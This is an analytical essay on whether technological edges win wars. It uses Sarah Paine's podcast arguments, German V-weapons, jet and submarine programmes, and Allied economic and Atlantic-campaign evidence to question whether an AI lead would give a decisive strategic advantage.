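# Nazi wonder weapons and the claim that a lead in AI would be decisive

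## What did Sarah Paine argue about technology and victory?

In 1944 Germany introduced the V-2, the first ballistic missile used in war, and the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first operational jet fighter. The Allies had no comparable missile and very few jets. Nazi propagandists had promised since 1943 that such "wonder weapons" would turn the war in Germany's favor, but Germany surrendered in May 1945.

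In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. He thought that the first group to build a machine far more intelligent than people might gain one. Germany in 1944 had a technical edge, in that it had weapons or methods its enemies lacked or had only in a worse form. If that edge did so little for Germany, there is some reason to doubt that an edge in AI would do so much more for anyone else.

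Sarah Paine, a historian of strategy, offers a general argument for that doubt. She taught for more than two decades at the US Naval War College, where American and foreign officers study. She trained in Russian and Chinese history and worked in archives in Russia, China, Taiwan and Japan. In January 2025 she told the Dwarkesh Podcast that she had stopped teaching and moved to research at the college's Maritime History Center. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, has interviewed her at length since 2023 and recorded a series of her lectures, each followed by questions. He presses her repeatedly on what decides a war, and her position is clearest when he disagrees with her.

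### Grand strategy

In an October 2023 interview, *Why dictators keep making the same fatal mistake*, Paine defines grand strategy as "the integration of all relevant instruments of national power" in pursuit of national objectives. These instruments are roughly the portfolios in a modern cabinet, so they include finance and diplomacy as well as the armed forces. Japan is her standard example of a state that stopped integrating them. Its leaders in the late nineteenth century knew one another and had held both civil and military posts, but by the 1930s the army dominated policy. The finance minister Takahashi Korekiyo warned that an empire would cost more than it brought in, and in 1936 rebel officers murdered him in his home.

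In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode on Japan, Paine calls the attack on Pearl Harbor an "A+ military operation" but a strategic disaster. The Japanese sank much of an American fleet with few losses, but they also turned an isolationist country into one bent on defeating them. Succeeding in an operation is different from succeeding in a war, and most of what a better weapon directly provides is operational success.

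Paine therefore calls an instrument decisive when "you actually get the goal that you're after from fighting". She thinks navies rarely are, while an army sometimes is, if the goal is to occupy a country of manageable size. Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" by a single goal, world domination. An edge that let a state take and keep a province it was fighting for could therefore be decisive in Paine's sense but fall far short of Bostrom's.

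### What she says wins wars

In the 2023 interview, Paine says that "superior alliance systems" win wars, which is the closest she comes to a slogan. Patel had asked her by email whether superior finance wins them, and she was talking about Ukraine and about Finland and Sweden giving up their neutrality. She was contrasting alliances with money, not with technology.

Paine explains why alliances matter so much in *How Hitler almost starved Britain*, a lecture of September 2025. She describes a good alliance as additive, because each member brings something the others lack and the members share it out where it does most good. The Soviet Union had a vast army, the United States had factories and aviation fuel, and Britain had a position at sea. Germany also added the economies of the countries it conquered, but it had damaged them in the conquest and then had to pay for occupying them. Paine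 argues that whether allies cooperate depends on whether they share a primary enemy. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all put Germany first, but Germany's main enemy was the Soviet Union, Italy's was Britain and Japan's was China, and those three hardly coordinated. Half of the American aid to the Soviet Union came by ship across the Pacific and then by the Trans-Siberian Railway, and Japan let the ships through even though it was Germany's ally.

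Paine did count technology among the things commanders depend on. When Patel praised the great American generals, she answered that their success rested on many other people. She named the British and Poles who helped break the German Enigma ciphers, Henry Ford's factories, the builders of the Liberty ships (mass-produced freighters), and the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which made the atomic bomb. The bomb is a poor example for the war against Germany, which had surrendered two months before the first atomic test, but it still supports her point about crediting individuals.

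### The game of takeaway

The 2025 lecture is mainly about how Britain, an island with a strong navy, survived against a power that dominated the continent. In the questions afterwards, Patel offered a rival theory, that the outcome depended on industry and had little to do with strategy. He said German submarines were sinking British shipping at a great rate, and the campaign failed only because the Americans could build ships faster than the Germans could sink them.

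Paine agreed that the productive base was important. She then proposed the "game of takeaway", in which you list the factors present in an outcome, remove one while leaving the rest alone, and ask whether the outcome would have been the same. She applied it to the Allied victory over the submarines in the Atlantic. She said the outcome would have been different without any one of cryptography, certain key technologies such as radar, the Americans' willingness to work closely with allies, and the design of new types of ship. She argued that the explanation is "probably a package of many things", and that people who back a single cause, such as air power or economic size, tend to be right that it is important and wrong to ignore the others.

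She had used the same reasoning earlier, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode on Japan. She argued there that many things were essential to the Allied victory, including American factories, which no enemy could reach during the war, and that the loss of any one would have changed the result. In the last lecture of the series, *Why Russia Lost the Cold War*, Paine (2025) similarly works through many explanations of the Soviet collapse, including American policy, the border conflict with China, falling oil revenue, ethnic revolts and the Catholic Church.

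The game tests whether a factor was necessary, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it, given everything else that was in place. Several factors can be necessary at once, so Paine is right that finding one important cause doesn't rule out the rest. But the test has limits that she doesn't dwell on. It doesn't rank factors, because a small part can be as necessary as a large one. A factor can also fail the test even though it contributed a lot, if something else could have replaced it. And a necessary factor may not be sufficient. For example, radar could have been indispensable in the Atlantic without being able to win anything for a side that had no escort ships to carry it.

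Nobody can rerun the war without Enigma to test whether the outcome would have changed. In the prepared part of the lecture, Paine says that removing any one factor *may* have changed the outcome, but the "may" is missing from her exchange with Patel. Her evidence supports only the weaker version. She is also wrong that the Germans never had radar. They had it before the war began, and the Allies had better radar by 1943, so her example shows a lead in quality over a rival with the same basic technology.

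### Limited and unlimited objectives

Patel didn't accept the game as Paine had set it up, and asked what "changing things" meant. He said almost any factor would have changed how long the war lasted, but he thought cryptography, radar and even a large German oil reserve would not have changed who won. The Axis had about a quarter of the combined output of the Allies, and he said the other side would have won if that ratio had been changed.

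This is a good objection. Paine was asking about the Atlantic campaign, while Patel asked about the whole war, in which the Allies had more room for setbacks. A factor can be necessary for winning a campaign in 1943 but unnecessary for winning the war by 1946 or 1947. The takeaway test gives a definite answer only when we specify the outcome, and the more broadly we define it, the fewer factors pass.

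Paine replied that it depends on whether the war is for limited or unlimited objectives, a distinction she draws in all her lectures. In *The war for India*, from January 2025, she defines a limited war as one fought for something less than regime change, so the governments that began it are still in place when it ends. An unlimited objective is to remove the enemy's government and, in the extreme form she attributes to Hitler in the east, to kill the enemy's people as well.

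Paine's counterexample to Patel was the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905. *How Imperial Japan defeated Tsarist Russia & Qing China* (Paine, 2025) starts from the difference in population, 47 million in Japan and 130 million in Russia. By every measure like those Patel was using, Russia should have won, but it lost badly. Paine gives two reasons: Japan wanted something very limited, and Russia had troubles at home and was willing to give up. She states the underlying principle in the India episode, that a war ends when the losers decide they have had enough. Output gives a country the means to fight, but its government will use all of them only if it thinks the stakes justify the sacrifice. Paine calls those stakes the "value of the object", and they can differ a great deal between the two sides.

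Paine's model of someone who understood this is Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian minister who unified Germany. Between 1864 and 1871 he fought Denmark, Austria and France, and took territory or influence from each without destroying any of the three states. Denmark and Austria cared less about their losses than Prussia cared about unification, so neither fought on. By the end, Prussia had risen from the weakest of the five European great powers to second behind Britain. Paine thinks that if Hitler had stopped in 1938, after absorbing Austria and the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, he would have been seen as a second Bismarck. Instead he went on to fight a war of extermination, which gave his enemies no reason to stop fighting because they expected to die if they lost. Paine calls this position "death ground", a term from a translation of the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu.

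Paine's reply to Patel is strong as a claim about wars in general. A smaller economy can beat a larger one that doesn't care enough to use its full weight, as Japan clearly did against Russia in 1905. For the Second World War, though, she seems in effect to concede most of what he said. Germany's aims in the east were unlimited, and the Allies responded by demanding unconditional surrender. States mobilise everything they have under those conditions, so a fourfold difference in output should matter.

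Paine also had another reply, which may be the better one. She tentatively suggested two ways the war might have gone differently. Germany could have spent the money for its surface fleet, which it could hardly use, on submarines. Another six months of sinkings at the peak rate might then have defeated Britain before the United States entered the war, though she admitted that she had not done the arithmetic. Or Hitler could have chosen not to declare war on the United States after Pearl Harbor. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode on Japan, she argued that Roosevelt would have struggled to explain a war with Germany in answer to a Japanese attack if Hitler had not declared war first. Both changes would have worked by altering who was fighting whom, and Patel's figure of one quarter holds only when American, Soviet and British output are counted together. On this reading, output and alliances are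 parts of the same explanation, since the choice of enemies and allies decided how much output each side could count on.

When Patel suggested that the Americans should have cut off aid to Stalin after 1943, once the Soviets were plainly winning, Paine replied that the war was closer than he thought and that nobody at the time was sure how it would end. That is a fair correction to hindsight, but people's uncertainty during a war is weak evidence that either side could have won.

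### Where this leaves technology

Paine's argument is more nuanced than "technology does not win wars." She considers codebreaking and radar necessary to the Allied victory in the Atlantic. She attributes Japan's surrender to three blows within four days, two atomic bombs and the Soviet invasion of Manchuria, so a weapon that only one side had was again part of a combination of factors. She also thinks that nuclear weapons have since altered the conditions on which the older combination depended. In the Second World War the enemy could not reach the American productive base, but now, she told the Dwarkesh Podcast, "all kinds of people" can strike the United States at home. That remark complicates any use of her work to argue that technology is secondary, because it implies that one technology has changed the military value of factories and oceans.

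Paine expects most technical edges to fall short because the other side responds. When Patel brought up cheap drones destroying expensive tanks in Ukraine, she said that warfare has always been asymmetric, with each side working out what the enemy has and then doing something different. She expected 3D printing in Ukraine to change things but declined to guess how much, as she generally does with questions about equipment.

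In the lecture on Britain and Germany, Paine mentions neither the V-2 nor the Me 262, and she doesn't discuss AI, so applying her argument to the wonder weapons means extending it. Using the takeaway game to remove the rockets and jets is uninformative, because Germany lost even with them. It is more useful to ask whether adding more of these weapons, or having the same ones two years earlier, would have brought Germany closer to anything it was fighting for. Patel considered an addition of this kind when he brought up oil, as did Paine when she brought up submarines. His would only have prolonged the war, while hers might have knocked out an enemy before the coalition against Germany was complete.

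## What did the V-2, the jets and the other new weapons achieve?

Germany first used the V-1 flying bomb, the Me 262 jet fighter and the V-2 rocket in combat between June and September 1944. A fourth new weapon, the Type XXI submarine, began its first combat patrol in the last days of the war. Having more of these weapons, or having them earlier, would have helped Germany only if nothing else limited their effect, and the limits differed from weapon to weapon.

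### The V-2

The V-2 was a rocket about 45 feet long that carried a one-ton warhead up to 210 miles. Army crews first fired it successfully at Paris and London on September 8, 1944. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), which drew on captured records and interviews with German officials, puts total output at roughly 6,000. About half were used in tests, and crews launched some 3,200 at the enemy.

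The engine burned for about a minute and sent the rocket to a height of 55 to 60 miles. The rocket then fell like an artillery shell and struck at around 3,000 feet per second, well over twice the speed of sound. No fighter or gun of 1944 could shoot it down. The launchers were also difficult to attack, because the crews needed little more than a small patch of hard ground and could drive away after firing. According to *The Long-Range Rocket*, a chapter of Basil Collier's official history of Britain's air defense, high-altitude photographs almost never showed the launch sites. People living near The Hague saw and heard the rockets go up and reported nearly every launch to London, but their reports came too late to prevent it.

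The same flight path made the V-2 inaccurate. Its gyroscopes could steer it only while the engine burned. The range of a ballistic missile depends roughly on the square of its speed when the engine cuts out, so an error of 1 percent in speed moves the point of impact by about 2 percent, or four miles on a 200-mile shot. Errors in direction added to the miss. The crews firing at London aimed at a point near Waterloo Station. Of the first 27 rockets that came down on or near Britain, 16 fell in the London region, and others landed in Essex and Sussex, on a mudflat in Kent and in the sea. Crews could hope to hit a city with the V-2, but not a dock or a bridge. In March 1945 the Germans fired 11 at the captured Rhine bridge at Remagen, and all of them missed.

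The roughly one thousand V-2s that landed in the London area killed about 2,700 people. Michael Neufeld, a historian at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, estimates total Allied deaths from the V-2 at a little over 5,000, mostly in London and Antwerp. That is fewer than two deaths per rocket launched.

More people died producing the V-2 than in V-2 attacks. After British bombers hit the development center at Peenemünde in August 1943, Hitler ordered production moved underground, and the SS sent concentration camp prisoners to enlarge the tunnels of an old mine near Nordhausen. *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor* (Neufeld, 2020) describes how the prisoners slept in the tunnels through the first winter, in the dust from day-and-night blasting. By the end of that winter, 3,000 had died, and the SS had shipped another 3,000 who were ill or dying to other camps. Of the 60,000 people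 who passed through the Mittelbau-Dora camp system, between 20,000 and 25,000 died. Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of those deaths to the V-2 and most of the rest to tunneling for aircraft factories, almost none of which were finished.

The V-2's military effect looks small beside ordinary bombing. At one metric ton each, 3,200 warheads come to 3,200 tons. In March 1945 alone, British Bomber Command, one of the two Allied bomber forces, dropped about 67,000 tons, nearly all of it on Germany. At that rate, it took about a day and a half to drop as much as the V-2s carried in their entire campaign of almost seven months. Adding some 22,400 V-1s, at a generous one ton each, brings the total for both missiles to 25,600 tons. That is less than two-fifths of Bomber Command's March tonnage, and about 1 percent of the 2.7 million tons that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS' Eye on Europe*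 gives for the whole Allied bombing campaign in Europe. The total also overstates what the missiles delivered, because it includes those that blew up on the way or fell in open country.

### The V-1

The V-1 was a small pilotless airplane, the first cruise missile in service. A simple pulsejet drove it at 350 to 450 miles per hour, an autopilot held its course, and a device that measured distance through the air ended the flight over the target. The Luftwaffe first launched it against London on June 13, 1944. Each V-1 took only about 800 man-hours to build and used little scarce material. The factory director estimated 7,500 man-hours for the thousandth V-2. German factories made about 30,000 V-1s.

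The V-1 had a real effect for a few weeks, when dozens came over by day and night and many families left London. Neufeld (2020), in *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"*, writes that Churchill was alarmed enough to propose dropping poison gas on German cities. V-1s killed about 6,200 people in Britain and destroyed some 200,000 homes. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *German V-Weapons* gives a death toll of more than 15,000 for the V-1 and V-2 together, across all the countries they hit.

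But the V-1 flew low, straight and no faster than the best Allied fighters, so the defenders could shoot it down. In July the British moved their anti-aircraft guns to the coast, and by August they were destroying far more of the bombs. Fewer than a quarter of the V-1s launched at London exploded in the target area. The V-1 had a range of only about 150 miles, and at the end of August Allied troops overran the launch sites on the French coast. After that, German bombers released small numbers of V-1s over the sea, while ground crews began firing at Antwerp, the port the Allies needed to supply their armies.

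V-1 production also fell short of the 9,000 a month Hitler wanted. It never got much beyond 3,000, because he didn't allocate enough sheet steel. According to the Survey, he could have done so, at least until the German railroads broke down. The V-1 was therefore the only one of the four weapons that Germany could have built many more of just by changing its priorities.

Air Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded Britain's air defenses, judged the flying-bomb campaign by its effect on the invasion. He wrote in his despatch, printed in The London Gazette (1948), that supplies kept crossing the Channel "unimpeded by the worst the flying bomb could do".

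### The Me 262

The Me 262 flew at about 540 miles per hour, roughly 100 faster than the best American escort fighter. It reached a test unit in April 1944 and began combat that summer. Messerschmitt built about 1,430, but fewer than 300 fought. Their pilots claimed to have shot down around 500 Allied aircraft, which was a lot for so few planes but a small loss for air forces that flew thousands of sorties a day. Allied pilots learned to wait near the airfields and attack the jets as they slowed to land.

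Engine problems delayed the jet more than Hitler's demand for a bomber, which several German generals blamed in their postwar memoirs. The airframe had flown on jet power in July 1942, and the Air Ministry approved it for production in June 1943, but the Survey found that the engine, the Junkers Jumo 004, was not ready for line production until June 1944. Volume deliveries to Messerschmitt began only in October. Hitler did insist on a bomber, and in May 1944 he was furious to learn that Messerschmitt was building fighters. But his order can't explain the delay in the two years before it, and it could have deprived the fighter units of a small supply of jets for some months at most.

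The engine was late partly because it was new and partly because Germany lacked the right metals. Turbine blades and combustion chambers must stay strong while red-hot, which normally requires alloys rich in nickel, cobalt or chromium. Junkers redesigned the engine to use very little of these metals and made many of the hot parts from ordinary steel with a protective coating. The redesigned engine was cheap enough to mass-produce, but it usually lasted only 10 to 25 hours before it needed an overhaul or replacement. Junkers had built about 6,000 engines by the end of the war, but only half went to Messerschmitt, and the rest were used for tests, spare parts and a jet bomber, the Arado Ar 234.

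Fuel and pilots mattered later, once there were jets to fly. The Me 262 burned a cheaper fuel than piston fighters did, but by the winter of 1944 Germany was short of every kind of fuel. The shortage had also cut new pilots' flying hours, and they then had to handle an engine that could catch fire or stop if they moved the throttle too fast. A senior American air officer told the Survey that, leaving aside the Americans' advantage in range, they would still have won in the air if the two sides had swapped fighters, because their pilots were better. He was talking about German fighters in general, and his claim is harder to defend for a jet that was 100 miles per hour faster. Even so, an expert pilot was worth more to the Luftwaffe in 1945 than another airframe.

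Historians, including Neufeld, now generally consider the engine the most important of these causes. Neufeld concludes that the jet arrived before its technology was ready. An order from Hitler in 1942 to build nothing but fighters would have produced airframes without engines.

### The Type XXI submarine

Earlier submarines were essentially surface ships that could dive for a while. Underwater they ran on batteries and could travel at only 7 or 8 knots, slower than most of the warships hunting them, and they had to surface often to recharge. The Type XXI had a streamlined hull and about three times the battery capacity. Submerged, it could reach 17 knots for a short time or travel 340 nautical miles at 5 knots, and it could recharge without surfacing by drawing air through a tube. Of the four weapons, it came closest to serving a strategy that Germany had already used with some success,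 since older boats had nearly cut Britain's supply lines before Allied escorts and aircraft defeated them in 1943.

To build the boat quickly, the armaments ministry under Albert Speer took most of the work away from the shipyards. Steel firms, many of them inland, made the hull in eight sections. Other plants fitted these with machinery and pipes, and barges carried them to three yards in Hamburg, Bremen and Danzig, where workers welded them together. In principle, many factories could then work on a boat at once, and a yard could finish it in weeks.

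But many of the inland firms had never built a ship, and Speer's ministry had ordered mass production without testing a prototype. Some sections didn't match closely enough to weld, so the yards had to rework them. The superchargers on the diesel engines didn't work as designed, which left the boats short of power on the surface. Parts of the hydraulic system ran outside the pressure hull, where the crew couldn't repair them at sea. The first boats entered service in mid-1944 and then spent months in repairs and training, while Allied aircraft bombed the yards and canals and mined the training waters in the Baltic.

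Germany planned more than 1,100 Type XXI submarines and completed 118. Two set out on war patrols just before the surrender, and neither sank anything. The finished boats cost 5.75 million Reichsmarks each, or about 680 million in total. Producing all 6,000 V-2s cost 300 to 600 million, at 50,000 to 100,000 marks each. In 1945 Germany got even less for its money from the Type XXI than from the V-2, though the submarine is ridiculed much less, perhaps because navies copied it after the war.

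### What Germany could have built instead

V-weapon production in 1944 and 1945 consumed resources equivalent to 24,000 fighters, according to the usual estimate, which comes from the Strategic Bombing Survey. Germany was building 36,000 aircraft a year at the time. Neufeld gives both figures in his history of the German rocket program, *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995), in a passage reproduced on the site Weapons and Warfare. He concludes that the missiles did shorten the war, as their advocates had promised, "but in favor of the Allies".

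Others who made the comparison got very different numbers. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked for Bomber Command during the war, recalled in The New York Review of Books that he had counted each V-2 he heard explode as one fewer German fighter. Hill thought a V-2 took as much effort as six or seven fighters. The 6,000 rockets would be equivalent to 6,000 fighters at Dyson's rate and around 40,000 at Hill's. Hill's figure is probably too high, because it puts the V-2 alone well above the Survey's total for both missiles together.

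Even 24,000 is far more fighters than Germany could have put in the air with the resources it wasted on the missiles. The figure converts labor and materials into airplanes, but by 1944 Germany was short of the fuel and pilots to use the planes it already had. The US Strategic Bombing Survey itself doubted whether the Luftwaffe could have used another 18,000 aircraft that Allied bombing had kept the factories from building. It also found that the missiles took little production directly away from the aircraft industry, although they competed with it for workers and materials.

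### Could more missiles, or earlier ones, have mattered?

The case for the V-1 is stronger than its record in London suggests, because it was cheap and made the Allies commit large resources against it. From August 1943 on, they flew nearly 69,000 sorties against V-weapon targets and lost more than 700 airmen and at least 154 aircraft. Between early June and the end of August 1944, during the Normandy campaign, they dropped 81,000 tons of bombs on those targets, over three times the combined weight of all the V-1 and V-2 warheads launched in the war. They also kept guns, balloons and fast fighters in England. By that measure, the V-1 may have been good value for Germany. The V-2 was worse value, partly because, as Neufeld points out, the Allies diverted fewer resources to a weapon they could not shoot down.

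Germany had also planned much heavier attacks. The Survey estimated that the launch sites under construction in northern France in the winter of 1943 could have fired more than 1,000 V-1s in 24 hours if Allied bombers had not wrecked them. Eisenhower and Churchill both worried that a heavy attack could disrupt the preparations for D-Day. German plans for the V-2 in early 1944 listed Portsmouth and Southampton as targets, and both ports were crowded with invasion shipping that spring. The Survey thought London might have fared very differently if the V-2 campaign had begun a year sooner with ten times as many rockets.

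A campaign ten times as large would have killed about 50,000 people, somewhat more than the Blitz of 1940 and 1941, and delivered 32,000 tons of warheads, about half the tonnage Bomber Command dropped in March 1945. Germany took many times that weight of bombs, lost several hundred thousand civilians and kept fighting, so there is little reason to think Britain would have given up. A delay to the invasion is more plausible, though neither missile was accurate enough to hit a harbor except by chance.

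It's also doubtful that Germany could have had those rockets in 1943. Early in 1944 about 80 percent of the V-2s fired in tests were still bursting in the air before reaching the target, and that June Hitler cut production to 156 a month until the engineers solved the problem. Georg Rickhey, who ran the underground factory, told the Survey that the weapon had not been ready when Hitler ordered it into production in July 1943. He added that the shortage of propellant alone made Hitler's plan to open the campaign with 5,000 rockets impossible.

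Hill also argued that the crews in Holland were hard to find because they fired so few rockets and kept almost nothing in store. To fire many more, they would have had to stockpile rockets and fuel near the launch area, where Allied heavy bombers could have hit the depots. This argument is persuasive for late 1944, when the Allies controlled the air over Holland. It is less persuasive for 1943, before they had that control, but the rocket didn't work then.

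### The missing warhead

A four-mile miss would have mattered much less with a warhead powerful enough to destroy a city. German physicists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin at the end of 1938, and fear of a German bomb led the Americans, British and Canadians to start their own project. In The National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), an interview about the engineer who led the V-2's development, Neufeld says that the German project never came "remotely close to building a bomb". Historians still argue about why. He doubts that a better design would have helped, since Germany would still have had to build enormous plants to separate uranium isotopes while Allied aircraft were bombing its factories. Ballistic missiles became a threat to whole countries only in the Cold War, after engineers gave them nuclear warheads, larger engines and much better guidance.

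## What decided the war, and which technologies mattered?

Patel told Paine that the Axis had about a quarter of the Allies' output. Economic historians find a smaller gap. Mark Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, compared the great powers on each side and found that the Allies had twice the GDP of the Axis in 1941, 2.1 times in 1942 and 3.1 times in 1944. Their lead grew mainly because the American economy nearly doubled between 1938 and 1944.

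Paine compared munitions output, saying that the United States produced about $100 billion worth and Germany less than $40 billion. Her figures match a 1946 estimate by Raymond Goldsmith, a former American war planner, which Harrison (1988) reprints in *Resource mobilization for World War II*. Goldsmith estimated that from 1942 to 1944 the United States made $100 billion of munitions and Germany $39 billion, at 1944 American prices. Paine also said that the Soviet Union alone produced more than Germany. That is true for the three years together, though Germany was slightly ahead in 1944.

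| | GDP in 1944 ($ billion, 1990 prices) | Munitions, 1942–44 ($ billion, 1944 prices) | Combat aircraft, 1942–44 | Tanks and self-propelled guns, 1942–44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,499 | 100 | 153,100 | 86,000 |
| Soviet Union | 362 | 41.5 | 84,800 | 77,500 |
| Britain | 346 | 31 | 61,600 | 20,700 |
| Germany | 437 | 39 | 65,000 | 35,200 |
| Japan | 189 | 13.5 | 40,700 | 2,400 |

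With Canada included, the Allies made 3.4 times as many munitions by value as Germany and Japan. Patel exaggerated the gap, but it was still very large.

The imbalance in oil was even greater. The historian Richard Evans writes in The New York Review of Books that Germany never had more than a million tons in reserve, while Britain had ten million in 1942 and over twenty million in 1944. He thinks the German army trapped at Stalingrad couldn't have broken out even if Hitler had allowed it, because its tanks and trucks didn't have enough fuel.

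The Allies had no such economic advantage on the Eastern Front, where most of Germany's ground forces fought. Paine says that between two-thirds and three-quarters of them were always in the east. Harrison's figures of 90 percent until 1943 and two-thirds after that are assumptions, not troop counts. By Paine's figures, the Soviets were tying down 228 Axis divisions at the time of the Normandy landings, compared with 58 in western Europe, Italy and elsewhere. Yet Soviet GDP was only 70 to 80 percent of Germany's from 1942 to 1944. The Soviet Union matched German munitions output by spending 61 percent of its national income on the war in both 1942 and 1943.

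### Why the weaker side came so close

Harrison divides the war into two periods. Until about the end of 1941, Germany and Japan won through surprise, speed and better-trained forces. He calls the quality of those forces "almost decisive". From 1942, it became a war of attrition, and the larger economies wore down the smaller ones.

Germany and Japan hoped to overcome their economic inferiority through conquest. Harrison added up the prewar GDP of all the territory each side held in 1942 and found that the Allies led by only 1.3 to 1, or 1.1 to 1 without China. But conquered economies shrank and were difficult to exploit. Broadberry and Harrison note in *The Economics of the Second World War*, a 2020 collection, that the economies of the countries Germany occupied had together been about twice the size of Germany's, but these countries supplied less than 30 percent of its war spending.

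Germany's military advantage gained it a great deal while its enemies were unprepared. It didn't win the war in that time because Britain and the Soviet Union kept fighting after defeats that German planners had expected to end their resistance. After 1941, German and Japanese skill in combat mostly delayed defeat.

### Did Germany waste its resources or lack them?

In *Why the Allies Won* (1995), the British historian Richard Overy argues that output alone did not settle the war. He stresses that some of the margins were narrow. War Room's *With such overwhelming numbers, how could the Allies not win?* quotes his description of the American victory over Japan's carriers at Midway as "ten bombs in ten minutes". He also argues that resources count only once a state has turned them into weapons and trained forces. The Wilson Quarterly's *Victory Under Scrutiny* gives figures from Overy's book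 showing that Germany produced almost four times as much coal and steel as the Soviet Union in 1943. But by Harrison's count, the Soviets built more than twice as many tanks that year. Overy blames Germany's failure to make better use of its resources on competing agencies, needlessly complicated designs and Hitler's belief that willpower mattered more than organization.

In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), Adam Tooze argues that Germany had little to waste. More Germans worked on farms than served in the armed forces, and output per worker in manufacturing was about the same as in Britain and far below the American level. In his view, Germany and Britain each produced roughly as many weapons as one would expect from their prewar industry. He thinks the main question about the Allied victory is why it took so long, and that historians have been too ready to believe Albert Speer, who insisted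 that better organization could have changed the result.

There is some evidence of German waste. Germany raised military spending from 40 percent of national income in 1940 to 64 percent in 1942, but its munitions output rose only from $6 billion to $8.5 billion. Part of the reason is that Germany spent about as much on military pay as on munitions in those years, while Britain and the United States spent roughly three to four times as much on munitions as on pay. But Tooze still has the stronger argument about Germany, because even if better management had doubled German munitions output from 1942 to 1944, Germany and Japan would have had only about half the Allied total.

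Overy's argument is stronger for the Soviet Union. Its GDP fell by a third between 1940 and 1942, and poor countries under that kind of attack usually collapsed, as Russia had in the First World War. Harrison treats Soviet survival as an exception to his rule. In *World War Two*, an essay for the BBC, Overy attributes it to the evacuation of more than 2,500 major factories, an army that learned from its defeats, and Stalin's decision in 1942 to give his generals more freedom. If the Soviet Union had collapsed, the ratios for 1943 and 1944 would have been quite different.

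Paine's emphasis on alliances also fits the Soviet case. The Americans supplied most of the Soviets' new railroad equipment, and Overy counts 363,000 trucks among the Allied supplies. American aid also added more than 15 percent to British output in 1944. An alliance between rich and poor countries is worth much less if the rich ones can't deliver supplies. Paine points out that Russia's allies couldn't have sent such aid in the First World War, because the railroads from the Pacific and from Murmansk were not finished until 1916 and 1917.

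### O'Brien's air and sea war

The historian Phillips Payson O'Brien rejects the usual view that the Red Army won the war on land. In *How the War Was Won* (2015), and in a chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's collection, he looks at where equipment went rather than where soldiers fought. German ground forces received only about a third of Germany's munitions. In July 1944, with enemy armies advancing from east and west, aircraft made up 48 percent of German munitions output and tanks less than 8 percent.

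O'Brien argues that the Allies destroyed most German and Japanese fighting power before it reached a battlefield. In his account, they did this in three stages, by cutting off the fuel and raw materials needed to build weapons, bombing the factories, and causing losses on the way to the front. The losses on the way to the front were largely indirect. Germany cut pilot training when it ran short of fuel, and the factories it moved to escape the bombers produced aircraft with more defects. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2024), an anonymous reader's account of O'Brien's book, reports that Germany lost 15,327 aircraft at the front in 1944 and about 15,000 more outside combat.

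Great land battles destroyed little equipment by comparison. According to O'Brien, German armor losses at Kursk, the largest tank battle of the war, were 0.2 percent of annual output. The review gives about 350 armored vehicles lost in the worst ten days, nearly 3 percent of the more than 12,000 built that year. The figures agree if O'Brien means a share of all munitions, since armor was less than a tenth of the total. Either way, Germany could replace the loss within weeks. Attrition on land was still considerable, though no single battle accounted for much of it. The review puts losses on the whole Eastern Front at 1,331 armored vehicles over two months, about two-thirds of what German factories built in that time.

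Equipment is also an incomplete measure. In *World War II*, a review of O'Brien's book, Harrison (2015) objects that Germany lost 800,000 men at Stalingrad as well as tanks and guns, and that both sides were fighting over territory, which only infantry could finally occupy. He accepts much of the argument but concludes that "the war was decided everywhere at once". He reasons from economics that ships, planes and infantry can partly replace one another, so a government should keep moving money to whichever adds most to its fighting power, until an extra dollar adds the same amount everywhere and no one kind of force is decisive.

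That conclusion depends on governments having spent their money well, and Germany's missile program suggests that at least one did not. It also concerns only the last dollar spent, whereas Paine's takeaway test removes a whole factor. An extra dollar can be equally useful in either of two forces even if a country could survive losing all of one but not the other.

### The Battle of the Atlantic

The Atlantic campaign is the best place to try Paine's test because it turned so suddenly. In May 1943, the Allies sank 41 U-boats, and Admiral Dönitz pulled the rest out of the North Atlantic. German yards delivered 270 submarines that year, an average of 22.5 a month, so in May the navy lost boats almost twice as fast as the yards replaced them.

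From the summer of 1941, the British could read the U-boats' Enigma messages within about 36 hours and steer convoys around the waiting submarines. Paine says this may have saved up to two million tons of shipping. In February 1942, the German navy added a fourth rotor to its machines, and the British could not read the messages again until December. The Allies lost 7.8 million tons of merchant ships that year, but Britain held out. Those losses cannot be attributed only to the interruption in codebreaking. U-boats had also begun attacking ships off the American coast, where the US Navy at first refused to organize convoys and lights on shore silhouetted the targets. The Germans were also reading British naval codes, and continued to do so until June 1943.

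Radar made the U-boats much easier to find at night and in fog. Despite what Paine says, the Germans had radar too, and their stations detected British bombers in December 1939. But in early 1943 Germany had no working centimetric radar, the kind that used waves about 10 centimeters long. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At a wavelength of 10 centimeters, an antenna one meter across gives a beam of about six degrees. Earlier airborne sets used 1.5-meter waves and would have needed an antenna 15 meters across to produce the same beam, which no patrol plane could carry.

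In 1940, British physicists made centimetric radar practical with the cavity magnetron, a new device for generating the waves, and gave it to the Americans the same year. By 1943, U-boats had receivers that warned of the older radar but not of the new kind. German engineers learned of the magnetron that February from a bomber shot down near Rotterdam. The U-boats had no suitable warning receiver until the autumn, however, so the Allied lead lasted through the months when it mattered most.

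Finding a submarine was useful only if the Allies could attack it. Long-range bombers and small aircraft carriers covered the middle of the ocean, which land-based planes had not been able to reach. An aircraft could help just by forcing a submarine to dive, because the submarine then usually fell behind the convoy. The Allies also had more escort ships, some of which carried the Hedgehog, a mortar that threw bombs ahead of the ship while the crew still had sonar contact with the submarine. With depth charges, which were dropped over the stern, the crew lost contact before they could attack.

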